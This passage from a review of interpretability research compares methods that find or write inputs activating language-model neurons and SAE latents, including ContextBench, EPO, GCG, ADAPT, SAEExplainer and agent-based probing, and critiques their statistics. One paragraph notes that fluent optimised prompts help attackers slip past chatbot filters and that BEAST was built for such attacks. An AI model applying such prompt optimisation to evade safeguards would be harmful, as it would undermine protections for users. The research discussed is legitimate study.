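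One known weakness of cross-entropy as a measure of fluency is that repetition lowers it. Suppose a phrase has an average cross-entropy of 5 per token the first time it appears and 0.1 per token in each later copy, because the model can predict it from the first. Four copies in a row then average (5 + 3 × 0.1)/4, or about 1.3, which is far below ordinary text. If the phrase also activates the feature, the search tends to repeat it. ContextBench therefore sets a lower limit of 3 on cross-entropy as well as an upper limit. Graham and colleagues add that cross-entropy favours generic sentences and depends on the language model that calculates it. Thompson and colleagues found that people understood prompts more easily when a larger model scored their fluency.

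Average cross-entropy can also hide a single very unlikely token. If eleven tokens each have a cross-entropy of 3 and the twelfth has 14, the average is 3.9, close to that of a typical short passage from the Pile. For the "example" neuron, Thompson and colleagues found the prompt `company-phone-number,email-address Exsample`, which has a cross-entropy of 3.89. It looks like part of a web form, so it may well be natural relative to the Pile, but few people would call it fluent English.

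The upper limit of 9 is generous. Graham and colleagues chose the range to match human writing, but Thompson and colleagues set their limit at 6, and their prompts near 9 contain fragments of code and broken words. The two groups used different models and text lengths, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, at ContextBench's length of 36 tokens, a text that averages 9 is about 10⁷⁸ times less probable than one that averages 4. Each method submits its most strongly activating text within the range, so EPO can score higher by using texts near the limit. Its 95.1% win rate over dataset examples therefore shows that it finds stronger activations within the permitted range, but not that its winning texts are as natural as the ones they beat.

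### Natural text can mislead too

Top dataset examples avoid these fluency problems, but the conclusions people draw from them can depend on the corpus. The clearest evidence is BERT's neuron 221, which seemed to have a different meaning in each of three corpora.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute such results partly to the corpora occupying separate regions of BERT's activation space. A simple classifier using only BERT's activations could tell with high accuracy which of their four corpora a sentence came from.

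This explains why the patterns differ, but not why they exist. Bolukbasi and colleagues argue that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. The top ten sentences along a direction often lie near one another, so they tend to share a topic even if the direction itself has no meaning. That would explain why random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. A consistent theme among a feature's top examples is therefore weak evidence that the feature represents that theme.

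People also see patterns that may not be there. Given ten sentences chosen at random, both annotators found a pattern 14% of the time. Annotators also differed widely in how many patterns they reported, with one reporting 23 in 40 sets of sentences and another 40 in 25 sets.

Some directions do have a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each corpus into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.9% showed it in all four corpora, which is still far more than expected by chance. They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

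Combining the datasets into one is not enough to prevent the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may avoid the illusion partly because it searched the Pile, which contains many kinds of text, and partly because it studied neurons that each predict one particular token. It concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text. The BERT results suggest this is common. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's top ten activations in two corpora, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, a combined top ten would come entirely from one corpus and hide the pattern in the other.

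Looking beyond the top-activating texts helps with this. Templeton and colleagues divided the range from zero to a latent's maximum activation into equal intervals and sampled texts from each. Their samples still depended on the corpus. They searched public datasets instead of Claude's training data, and warn that latents concerned with Claude's conversations with users may not show up clearly in these datasets.

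A more recent study of SAE latents, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), found a different kind of instability. It scored automatic descriptions of latents on the Pile, C4 (another web collection), Wikipedia and computer code. Its measure of reliability, which would be 1 if each latent kept the same score across corpora, ranged from 0.02 to 0.41. Differences between Wikipedia and code could reflect latents that specialize in one or the other. But the Pile and C4 contain similar text, and by one scoring method, the ten best-described latents on each overlapped less than chance would predict.

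Van der Ben and colleagues also drew new random samples from a single corpus, and reliability was about as low, between −0.08 and 0.35. Much of the variation therefore seems to come from which examples happen to enter the sample, so the low reliability across corpora does not show that the latents mean different things in different corpora. The practical problem is the same for someone labeling a particular latent, though, because another sample might lead to a different label.

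A label can also be wrong because the corpus rarely shows a word outside its usual contexts. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examined a latent that had been automatically described as "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". The word "coffee" on its own did not activate it. The latent responded mainly to whatever followed phrases such as "cup of" or "drank", including "cup of poison". In ordinary text those phrases nearly always introduce a drink, so the top examples fit the wrong description. Testing a few hand-written variations was enough to reveal the mistake.

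A search can try such variations systematically. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) put every token in a model's vocabulary into a short template and recorded which ones activated a latent. This required neither a corpus nor gradients. An AI agent then wrote and refined a description. Its descriptions scored 88.5% in a test that used newly generated text, compared with 91.4% when it started from stored dataset examples. For latents that respond to particular words, checking every token is simpler than a gradient search and can't get stuck. But a search with the bare template would have missed the "cup of" latent, because no token would have had the right words before it. The agent can change the template, but it first has to guess that context matters.

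EPO varies the trigger and the context together, so it could in principle find "cup of poison" without a hint. It still depends on a corpus, because the language model that scores fluency learned what is probable from its training text. EPO also favours whatever gives the highest activation, so for a neuron like 221 it might return only one of the three patterns, or a combination of words that fits none of them.

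## ADAPT: a test of whether fluency makes optimised prompts easier to interpret

EPO gives up some activation to keep its prompts fluent. Thompson and colleagues accepted this trade-off because they expected prompts optimised only for activation to be gibberish that people would struggle to interpret. Shabalin, Tan and colleagues took the same view in *Evolutionary Prompt Optimization for SAE Feature Visualization* (2024), which applied EPO to latents in two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 1 2B. In February 2026, Cardoso and colleagues introduced a new search method, ADAPT, and tested this assumption by asking people to rate prompts found with and without a fluency penalty.

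They argue that fluency is clearly useful in attacks on chatbots but less so in interpretability. An attacker may need fluent text to get past filters that reject improbable prompts. An attacker also specifies only the chatbot's output, which many different internal mechanisms could produce, whereas an interpretability search specifies the latent to activate. But specifying the latent doesn't determine how the prompt activates it, so this argument is weaker than it looks. A string like "example f.ie." may activate a latent by a route that ordinary text seldom uses.

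### How ADAPT searches

ADAPT grew out of problems with GCG, whose results depend heavily on luck. When Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same starting prompt, the median gap between the best and worst final activation was 20% of the top dataset example's activation. Starting from text written by a language model gave higher activations than starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons. The researchers chose those two starting prompts because they had done best and worst out of six, so the usual benefit of starting from likely text may be smaller.

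ADAPT therefore begins with a beam search. It takes thousands of one-token prompts, extends them with high-probability next tokens from the language model, and keeps the 30 prompts with the highest activation. It then tries 32 extensions of each of those, and so on up to a length of 10 tokens. ADAPT measures activation on the last token, so if the search could only add tokens at the end, a latent that responds to a single word would force it to repeat that word, giving something like "foo foo foo". The search therefore also inserts tokens in the middle, which can improve the context while keeping the important word at the end.

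Several beam searches run independently, and ADAPT keeps their prompts in three separate groups. Each group is guaranteed two of the ten places, and the groups compete for the other four. This stops near-copies of one early success from taking over the population, as Cardoso and colleagues believe they do in EPO.

For the next 25 rounds, ADAPT replaces tokens using GCG's gradient shortlist in about half the rounds and sampling from the model's own predictions for that position in the rest. The two sources tend to miss different useful tokens. For example, gradient scores tend to be too low for punctuation and formatting tokens that would raise the activation, but the model's predictions often include these tokens.

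ADAPT scores each candidate prompt t in round i as

f(t) − λᵢ max(0, H(t) − τ)

where f(t) is the activation, H(t) is the average cross-entropy and τ is a threshold below which a prompt pays no penalty. The weight λᵢ grows during the run:

λᵢ = λ_max / (1 + exp(−s(i − m)))

Here m is the round in which the weight reaches half its maximum, and s controls how suddenly it rises. Cardoso and colleagues set λ_max to 3. If s were 0.5, the weight would be 0.02 ten rounds before m, 1.5 at m and 2.98 ten rounds after it. The search therefore optimises almost entirely for activation at first, and gives fluency substantial weight only after it has found prompts that activate the feature. At the end, ADAPT returns the surviving prompt with the highest activation, however fluent it is.

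### Activation on 486 latents

Cardoso and colleagues compared ADAPT with GCG, EPO and BEAST, a gradient-free beam search developed to attack chatbots. They tested the methods on 486 SAE latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, chosen to vary in the same three respects as those in ContextBench. The table shows the share of latents on which the first method in each pair reached a higher activation than the second.

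| First method | Second method | First method higher |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | BEAST | 84.0% |
| ADAPT | EPO | 78.6% |
| ADAPT | GCG | 70.4% |
| GCG | EPO | 63.2% |
| GCG | BEAST | 56.4% |
| BEAST | EPO | 50.2% |

ADAPT's average activation ratio also matched or exceeded every other method's in all six layers. GCG was the best of the older methods in the early layers, while BEAST was slightly ahead of it in the last ones. Each often succeeded on latents where the other failed, so it's plausible that ADAPT gains from combining beam search with gradients. But the benchmark compares only complete methods, so it doesn't measure how much the separate groups or the late penalty contribute.

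EPO's results may have been worse because it tried few candidates. It ran for 50 rounds with six prompts and up to 32 new candidates per prompt in each round, or at most 9,600 candidates per latent. Thompson and colleagues had used 300 rounds of 256 candidates, or 76,800.

### Stronger penalties lowered activation

A fluency penalty might make prompts easier to interpret, and it might also help the search itself. GCG often gets stuck, and a penalty could steer it away from regions of gibberish where no single token swap increases the activation. A perfect search would not reach a higher activation with the penalty, and might reach a lower one, because it would have to satisfy the penalty as well.

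Cardoso and colleagues tested this by adding λH(t) to GCG's objective as a penalty, with λ set to 0.3, 1, 3 or 9. They used 50 latents from the last three of their six layers, with extra weight on those where GCG had been slow to reach the top dataset example's activation or had never reached it. If the penalty helps when GCG gets stuck, the benefit should appear on latents like these. Instead, higher values of λ lowered activations across the whole set.

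This is good evidence that a constant penalty doesn't help the search. But as Cardoso and colleagues point out, we can infer little from it about ADAPT's own penalty, because that penalty is weak in the early rounds, when the search settles on a region.

Shabalin and colleagues had run into a similar conflict when they tried to activate two GPT-2 latents with one prompt. One latent responded to text about legalization and the other to Wonder Woman. EPO succeeded only when they made the fluency penalty very weak. They also changed how the two activations combine. With a simple sum, activations of 10 and 0 score as well as 5 and 5, so the search can ignore one latent. They used

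(a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10

which gives 10 for the first pair and 5,120 for the second.

Cardoso and colleagues used the same formula with ADAPT. For a latent about Marvel films and another about magnets, ADAPT found `times aanki Stark magnet first unveiled as the`. Tony Stark is a Marvel character, so both subjects are easy to spot even though the text is close to nonsense.

### Three raters and 60 latents

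Cardoso and colleagues compared prompts from plain GCG, GCG with λ = 1, and ADAPT to test whether a penalty makes prompts easier to interpret. They used the 50 latents from the penalty experiment and 10 more with an activation ratio above 1, meaning that the optimised prompt activated the latent more strongly than the top dataset example did.

Three raters, one of them an author of the study, saw one prompt from each method in random order. They also saw an explanation of the latent written by the researchers, and its top dataset examples. They rated each prompt on this scale:

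| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | no pattern |
| 2 | roughly the right subject, but otherwise unreadable |
| 3 | a pattern that makes sense given the explanation, but not from the prompt alone |
| 4 | a clear pattern that differs from the examples, for instance in another language |
| 5 | an obvious pattern that matches the examples |

For plain GCG, activation and rating correlated at 0.645. Prompts with an activation ratio above 1 were overwhelmingly interpretable, although GCG's objective doesn't favour fluency. At lower activations the relationship was less clear. Adding the penalty made no significant difference to the average rating, though if anything it moved ratings slightly toward the middle of the scale. ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher than the others.

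Interference could plausibly explain the link between activation and readability. An SAE has far more directions than the activation vector has dimensions, so the directions overlap, and a prompt can activate a latent slightly by activating many unrelated ones. For example, if ten unrelated directions are each active with a strength of 20 and have a cosine similarity of 0.05 with the target, together they add 10 × 20 × 0.05 = 10 to the target's activation. An activation of 10 might therefore come entirely from interference, while one of 100 would be hard to reach without the pattern that the latent detects. Similarly, the "example" neuron in Pythia-12B showed a clear theme only at activations above about 5.

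The correlation compares different latents, and some are easier to both activate and recognize than others. A latent for magnets is easy to activate, because many words will do, and easy to recognize in a jumble of tokens. One that responds to a subtle grammatical structure may be hard to activate and hard to recognize. Such differences would produce a correlation even if raising a particular latent's activation did not make its prompts more readable. Adding ten latents because they had high activation ratios may also have increased the correlation. Comparing ADAPT and GCG prompts for the same latents gives better evidence of whether higher activation improves readability, but the two methods differ in more than activation.

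### Was λ = 1 enough to make the prompts fluent?

A fluency penalty can show whether fluency helps only if it makes the text more fluent. Cardoso and colleagues don't report the cross-entropy of the prompts that people rated, and λ = 1 may have been weak for these latents. If a swap lowers a prompt's cross-entropy from 12 to 5, a penalty with λ = 1 raises its score by 7 points. That is a large gain for the "example" neuron, whose highest recorded activation was about 10. But most of the rated latents came from late layers, where activations in Gemma 2 2B tend to be much larger. As a rough guide, *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026) gives maximum activations of 127 for an ice cream latent and 184 for a lemon latent in a late layer of the larger Gemma 2 9B. Seven points would be 4% to 6% of those. Thompson and colleagues had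 warned that their settings suited features on roughly the same scale as cross-entropy, and that others would need rescaling.

Even with a penalty of the right strength, this experiment could miss a benefit from fluency. The penalty would tend to lower activation, and prompts with lower activation got lower ratings, so the benefit and the loss could cancel out and leave the average rating unchanged. Comparing fluent and garbled prompts that activate the same latent equally strongly would avoid this problem.

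ADAPT's higher ratings don't establish that fluency makes prompts easier to interpret either. Its prompts may well be more fluent than GCG's, because they start from likely tokens, half of its rounds use tokens that the model predicts, and it has its own fluency penalty. But they also tend to produce higher activations. Either difference could explain the ratings, and raters saw no version of ADAPT without the penalty.

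Still, a stronger penalty might not have helped much. Shabalin and colleagues describe a latent for warnings about explicit material that depended only on the last few tokens before the point where it was active. Raising the penalty easily made the earlier part of the prompt more fluent, but that part didn't help in interpreting the latent. The penalty also sometimes favoured text that wasn't fluent, because the model assigned high probability to fragments such as "increa" and "secon" at the very start of a prompt. These fragments kept appearing until the researchers placed the usual opening of a chat message before the prompt.

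Readers can probably often recognize a latent's pattern in gibberish if the gibberish strongly activates the latent. It is still unclear whether they would recognize it more easily in fluent text.

### What the raters were judging

The raters already knew what each latent was supposed to respond to. Someone who has just read that a latent responds to magnets will notice "magnet" among seven meaningless tokens, but might not know which token matters without the explanation. A rating of 3 is supposed to cover prompts that make sense only with help, but people are poor at judging what they would have understood without information they already have. Asking people to predict which new texts activate the latent, as participants did with photographs in the vision experiments, would be a stricter test, especially if they saw only the optimised prompt.

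Some of the most useful results also get lower marks on this scale. If the examples are all in English, a prompt showing that the latent responds to the same idea in Spanish gets a 4, while one that repeats the examples gets a 5. A prompt that reveals a mistake in the explanation might get a 1. Shabalin and colleagues had labelled one latent "something is prohibited", but concluded that the label was probably wrong because EPO's prompts for it were mostly about meetings. A rater who trusted the label would have marked those prompts as failures.

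Agreement between the raters was modest. Cardoso and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

and obtained 0.650, so the raters disagreed about 35% as much as they would have by chance. Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori (2024), in *K-Alpha Calculator*, repeat the usual guidance that 0.80 is satisfactory, 0.67 to 0.79 supports only tentative conclusions, and anything lower is poor. ADAPT's study falls just short of the tentative range. Random disagreement usually hides real differences and weakens correlations, so it is a bigger problem for the finding that λ = 1 made no difference than for the correlation of 0.645.

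Bias is more of a concern for ADAPT's own score. The random order hid which method had produced each prompt, but an author who had read hundreds of prompts could probably often tell GCG's from ADAPT's. The reported significance, p < 10⁻⁸, also looks too strong. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test used here adds up the ranks of the differences, and with 60 latents the ranks sum to at most 60 × 61 / 2 = 1,830. The reported statistic is 4,459.5, so the researchers must have entered more than one comparison per latent, most likely each rater's score separately. Because three raters' scores for the same prompt are not independent evidence, ADAPT's advantage is less certain than the p-value suggests, though it may well be real.

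These results come from one model with about two billion parameters and one family of SAEs, as Cardoso and colleagues acknowledge. Larger models may have more latents for abstract patterns, which could be harder to recognize in a jumble of ten tokens than a word like "magnet".

### Why GCG and EPO change places

GCG reached a higher activation than EPO on 63.2% of the latents in ADAPT's benchmark, but in ContextBench, EPO beat GCG on 92.4%. Both figures are for SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B, but the two groups set up the methods differently and counted different outputs.

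| | ADAPT's benchmark | ContextBench |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | best of six independent prompts | one prompt per run |
| EPO | six competing prompts | eight competing prompts, three runs |
| Tokens per prompt | 10 for GCG, 8 to 15 for EPO | 36 |
| Rounds | 50 | 150 |
| Activation measured | on the last token | on the most active token |
| Outputs that count | all | cross-entropy from 3 to 9 |
| EPO beats GCG | 36.8% | 92.4% |

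Independent attempts are valuable when a search often gets stuck. If one attempt finds a latent's pattern 30% of the time, at least one of six independent attempts will find it 1 − 0.7⁶ = 88% of the time. EPO's six prompts compete in one population and soon become variations of a single prompt at different levels of fluency, so they don't count as six independent attempts. Cardoso and colleagues describe EPO as roughly a single GCG search that puts its extra effort into fluent variants, and they expected it to lose to the best of six independent GCG searches. GCG didn't have this advantage in ContextBench, because Graham and colleagues ran it with a single prompt.

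ContextBench's limits on cross-entropy also hurt GCG, which isn't designed to stay within them. Only 124 of its 306 texts (41%) qualified, compared with 754 of EPO's 838 (90%), so for many latents GCG's strongest text didn't count. The reported percentages fit 73 wins for EPO, 5 for GCG and one tie, which covers only 79 of the benchmark's 102 latents from this model. Latents for which GCG produced no acceptable text were apparently left out of the comparison rather than counted as losses.

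The limits are probably not the main reason for the reversal. When Graham and colleagues included every text, EPO still had a higher average activation ratio than GCG, at 3.33 against 2.18. EPO's average includes weaker prompts kept for their fluency, so its best prompts were presumably further ahead. These ratios have the measurement problems described earlier, but they suggest that GCG would have lost in ContextBench even without the limits. Producing only one prompt per run probably hurt GCG more than the limits did, and the longer prompts and extra rounds may also have mattered.

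The ranking also changes within ContextBench, where GCG beat EPO on 68% of latents when the target was average activation over the whole text. A direct comparison would use the same number of independent starts and the same number of model runs for both methods, and report the winners with and without a limit on cross-entropy.

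## Inputs written by a language model from a description of the feature

A language model can write fluent text on almost any subject, so a researcher who uses one to write probe inputs doesn't need a fluency penalty, but the model needs a description of what to write about. Usually, one model reads examples that activate a feature and drafts the description. Another model, which sees only the description, writes texts that should activate the feature and neutral texts that should not. The researcher runs all the texts through the model under study and compares the activations. If the description is right, the first group should activate the feature much more than the neutral texts do.

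### Scoring a description

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, asked Gemini 1.5 Pro for five activating and five neutral sentences per description. They counted a sentence's activation as its highest value on any token, since a feature may respond to a single word. With A for the activating sentences and N for the neutral ones, a description passes if

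(1/5) Σ f(x) over A > (1/5) Σ f(x) over N

The input score is the percentage of features whose descriptions pass.

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter measure called generative accuracy, the share of activating sentences that reach more than half the activation of the top dataset example.

Suppose the activating sentences have activations of 7, 0, 0, 2 and 0, and the neutral ones 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0. The averages are 1.8 and 0.2, so the description passes the first test. But if the top dataset example has an activation of 10, only one of the five activating sentences exceeds half of that, so generative accuracy is 20%. A description can therefore pass the first test even if only one of its sentences activates the feature strongly.

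A wrong description is also more likely to pass the input score for a neuron than for an SAE latent. If the description is completely wrong, a latent is usually inactive on all ten sentences, and a tie at zero counts as a failure. A neuron's output is rarely exactly zero, so a wrong description should pass about half the time. This may partly explain why descriptions based on top dataset examples passed for 86% of the neurons that Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested, but for only 30% to 57% of the latents, depending on the SAE.

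### Descriptions based on a feature's effects

A feature also influences what the model writes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used this to describe features without searching for top examples. A language model's last step multiplies its final activation vector by a matrix W to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Their VocabProj method applies the same step to the feature's own direction v:

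scores = W · LayerNorm(v)

where LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling. A describing model then reads the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. Their other method, TokenChange, sets the feature to a high value while the model reads 32 short passages and records which tokens' scores change most. For Gemma 2 2B, both need less than a hundredth of the computation of even a small dataset search.

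The researchers also measured how well a description fits a feature's effects. They generated three sets of texts, one with the feature amplified and two with a different random feature amplified in each. A judging model then picked the set that best matched the description. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. The table gives the results for latents trained on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to.

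| Basis of the description | Gemma 2 2B: input score | Gemma 2 2B: output score | Llama 3.1 8B: input score | Llama 3.1 8B: output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top dataset examples | 56.6% | 49.2% | 30.3% | 71.8% |
| VocabProj | 50.1% | 56.5% | 18.2% | 64.2% |
| TokenChange | 44.7% | 54.9% | 21.4% | 72.0% |
| All three | 66.6% | 64.9% | 36.0% | 71.2% |

For Gemma, the output-based methods were better at describing what a latent does and worse at describing what activates it. For Llama, they had no clear advantage even on the output score. For both models, combining all three sources gave much better input scores than using top dataset examples alone.

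The text that activates a feature can differ considerably from the feature's effect on the model's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active mainly on text about business competition and makes words about war more likely, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". A language model given only the description "war" would probably write battle scenes, which might not activate the feature.

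### Activating latents thought to be dead

Output-based descriptions are most useful when dataset search finds nothing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that up to 29% of the latents in some Gemma 2 SAEs were "dead", meaning that they never activated on the texts searched. They took 1,850 of these latents and used VocabProj and TokenChange to create prompts for each one. Gemini wrote 150 sentences from the descriptions, and a program made 1,450 sequences from the tokens, ranging from single tokens to random combinations of up to 32.

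Of the latents, 576 were activated by at least one prompt, and 491 of those were in the residual stream. One had the description "gaming, focusing on players, gameplay, and game mechanics". A line about player agency and branching narratives activated this latent, and amplifying the latent made the model write about games.

But sentences written by Gemini account for only 70 of the successes (12%), while 423 (73%) came from prompts containing just the start-of-text marker and one token. The token sequences had almost ten times as many attempts, which helps explain the difference. A lone token at the start of a text is also unusual input, and any activation counted as success, so the result shows that many of these latents can be active, but not that they do anything on ordinary text.

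### Training the describing model on activations

*SAEExplainer* uses the activations to train the model that writes the descriptions, while most of this work uses them only to grade finished descriptions. The describing model is a chat version of the model under study. The researchers insert the latent's direction into this model's activations, and it writes a description without reading any example texts. They first fine-tuned it to imitate descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE latents.

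They then had it write six descriptions for each of several thousand new latents. Another model wrote four short texts from each description e, and the description's score was the highest activation that any of them reached:

s(e) = max f(t) over the four texts t

For each latent, they paired the best description with one that scored lower, usually by at least 15%, and trained the describing model to prefer the better one, then repeated the process with the improved model.

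The tests used 300 new latents from each layer. The baselines were another trained describer and three models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) that wrote descriptions from top dataset examples. The table compares the trained model with the best baseline on each measure.

| Model and layer | Generative accuracy: best rival | Generative accuracy: trained model | Output score: best rival | Output score: trained model |
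|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 40.0% | 46.1% | 63.3% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 49.4% | 54.5% | 64.0% | 72.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 55.7% | 58.4% | 71.7% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 49.7% | 52.3% | 75.7% | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 44.4% | 53.6% | 64.0% | 67.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 18.8% | 26.6% | 40.0% | 38.3% |

Generative accuracy improved in every layer, but in most layers around half of the texts still fell short. In layer 22 of the largest model, every method's output score was close to the 33% expected from guessing.

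A test with three people is more convincing because it did not depend on generated text reaching a high activation. Given a description, they picked which of two similar texts activated the latent. They were right 87% of the time with the trained model's descriptions, 81% with Claude's, and 62% with Neuronpedia's defaults.

### Dart and "Hates"

Neuronpedia described one latent in Gemma 2 9B as responding to web development and programming instructions. A sentence written from that description, about a button in an HTML template, did not activate the latent. The description from the model trained in *SAEExplainer* instead referred to the programming language Dart, its core library and terms such as "Zone", "async" and "Future". A sentence written from this description produced an activation of 135.5, above Neuronpedia's recorded maximum of 80.6.

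For a latent in Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-5 suggested third-person verbs ending in "-s", but a sentence about an analyst who "checks" figures and "signs" a report did not activate it. The trained model suggested film titles containing "Hates", and a sentence listing invented titles such as "The Dog Hates Mondays" produced an activation of 12.4, compared with a recorded maximum of 3.0.

These activation ratios of 1.7 and 4.2 show that a method without gradient search can produce readable text that activates a feature more strongly than the top dataset example does. In ContextBench, by contrast, GPT-4o's sentences averaged less than half the top example's activation.

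Neither sentence shows exactly what the latent responds to. The Dart sentence has five technical terms in about 20 words, and any of them could be responsible. The other sentence doesn't show whether the film titles matter. Testing "The Dog Loves Mondays" and "my dog hates Mondays" would help show whether the latent responds to the word itself, its capital letter, or the title around it.

The low recorded maximum for "Hates" also makes it easier to score well on generative accuracy. A sentence would count as a success at an activation of 1.5, about an eighth of what the list of films reached.

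Training on the highest activation can also make descriptions too narrow. Suppose a latent activates at about 5 on most hot drinks and 12 on espresso. Texts written from the description "hot drinks" might reach 6, while texts written from "espresso" would reach 12. The training would favour "espresso", although that description leaves out most of what activates the latent.

*SAEExplainer* reports signs of this problem. When the researchers increased the number of candidate descriptions per latent from two to ten, which selects more strongly for activation, generative accuracy rose but the output score fell. They attribute this to narrower descriptions. The drop seems modest at the setting they chose, since the first round of this training had raised the output score by five points in another test.

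### How a wrong description can pass

The latent with the description "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" responded mainly to whatever follows phrases like "cup of", even when that was poison. A writing model given that description would naturally produce sentences about people drinking cups of coffee. Those sentences would activate the latent and unrelated neutral sentences would not, so the description would pass the test despite being wrong. The writing model learned from ordinary text, where "coffee" and "cup of" often appear together, so its sentences contain the same correlation that led the describing model to the wrong description.

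The instructions for the writing model make this worse. Gur-Arieh and colleagues told it to use words from the description, to interpret the description literally and not to generalize. They also asked for neutral sentences that were "completely unrelated". Such sentences reveal little about where a feature stops responding. A more difficult neutral sentence for the coffee latent would mention coffee without "cup of" or "drank". *SAEExplainer* used the same instructions, and in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, activations averaged less than 1 on neutral sentences for every method, compared with 18 to 29 on activating ones.

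The generated inputs also don't test triggers that the description leaves out. If someone had described BERT's neuron 221 only from the Quora questions, the writing model would have produced questions about songs, and nothing in the description would have led it to write about people pulling business cards out of their pockets. A description that covers only one of a feature's three triggers can therefore reach a generative accuracy of 100%.

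Low scores can mislead as well, because generated text differs in style from the corpus. The test prompt in *SAEExplainer* asks for ordinary English sentences. The sentence about the HTML button is prose about code, so a latent that responds to real HTML might not activate on it even if the description were right. Tian and colleagues also found that some latents fail to activate on texts that people can't tell from real activating examples.

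These scores therefore measure different things. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) point out in *FADE* that the field has no standard way to evaluate descriptions.

### Agents that revise their texts

An agent can use the activations to decide what to test next. Han and colleagues gave GPT-5 the ten dataset examples that most activated a latent and had it propose four explanations. For each explanation, the agent wrote a text, measured the latent's activation, and then accepted, rejected or revised the explanation, or tried another text. It could accept several explanations for one latent, which suits latents with more than one trigger.

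The researchers compared the agent with a single-pass method that also used GPT-5, testing ten latents from each of four layers in each of three models. Averaged over the 12 layers, generative accuracy was 0.30 for the single-pass method and 0.59 for the agent. They also had a model predict activations from each description, on corpus text that the describing model had not seen. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was only slightly higher for the agent, at 0.71 compared with 0.64.

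The agent improves its descriptions by testing them on generated text, so the gain is largest there, as expected. The smaller gain on corpus text is better evidence that the descriptions became more faithful. With only 120 latents in total, the size of either gain is uncertain.

Some agents include difficult cases from the start. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a workflow that generates 24 texts by default, divided into positive, negative, edge and adversarial cases. The agent revises its explanation, aiming to predict at least 80% of them correctly. It also reports accuracy for each category, because overall accuracy can be high even when the explanation fails on one category. If six of the 24 texts were edge cases, an explanation that got four of those wrong and every other text right would still score 83%.

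An agent still has to think of a trigger before it can write a text that tests for it. The agent built by Liu and colleagues avoids this for single words by trying every token in the vocabulary. It also saves strategies that worked, to use them on later latents.

### Agents that generate and edit images

The same approach works for vision models. MAIA, which Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an agent that writes short programs to run experiments on a vision model. In *AnyBottle* (2026), which reuses MAIA to label visual concepts, the agent can retrieve the images that activate a feature most, generate images from text prompts, edit existing images and measure the feature's activation on any of them. It is advised to try one to three prompts or edits at a time and has to reach a conclusion after 25 rounds. Unlike the search by Carnemolla and colleagues, MAIA needs no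 gradient from the vision model.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) adds a check on the agent's conclusion. The agent studies the score a model gives to a concept such as "teddy bear", rather than a hidden feature. After the agent reaches a conclusion, a separate language model writes two sets of image prompts. Both sets include the concept, but only one includes the property hypothesized to raise the score. If the resulting images' scores don't differ enough between the two sets, the agent runs more experiments. It usually stops after two to four rounds.

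In the teddy bear example, the agent first concluded that the model responded more strongly to educational settings. The highest-scoring test images showed a child interacting with the bear, which gave the agent a narrower explanation to test.

The researchers also built 130 models for which they knew the right answer, something nobody has for an ordinary SAE latent. Each combines an object detector with a detector for some other property, such as a beach in the background. If the detector finds the object, the model's score is

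score = O(x) if the property is present, and αO(x) if it is absent

where O(x) is the object detector's score and α is between 0 and 1. A smaller α makes the property more important. On these models, the agent's answers improved as it went through more rounds of checking. It also found that the image model CLIP relies on classroom backgrounds to recognize teachers, and that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

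*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) applies a similar procedure to neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. It describes each neuron in words, based on the images that excite or suppress the neuron most, and a generator then draws new images from the description. The researchers test these images on a "digital twin", a model that predicts the neuron's responses, so a wrong description can pass if the twin is wrong in the same way.

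### Matched pairs

The main advantage of written inputs is that a writer can change one property and keep the rest the same. This can separate causes that nearly always occur together in a corpus, such as a mower and grass.

Neuronpedia described a latent in Qwen3-4B as responding to negative contractions ending in "n't". Han and colleagues' agent tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the latent, and concluded that it responds to "can't". They also report that another latent in the same model responds to "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", but not to "Ingolstadt", "Amsterdam" or "hamster". The top dataset examples could not have ruled out the last three words, because those examples include only inputs that activate the latent.

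Some comparisons change much more than one property. In Gemma 2 2B, a latent that Neuronpedia linked to thread synchronization, which keeps parts of a program from interfering with each other, was active on code that uses locks. It was inactive on "He turned the lock on the door," so the word "lock" is not enough to activate it. But the sentence differs from the code in almost every other way, so the comparison doesn't show what else the latent needs. A comment inside a program that mentions a door lock would be a closer match for the code.

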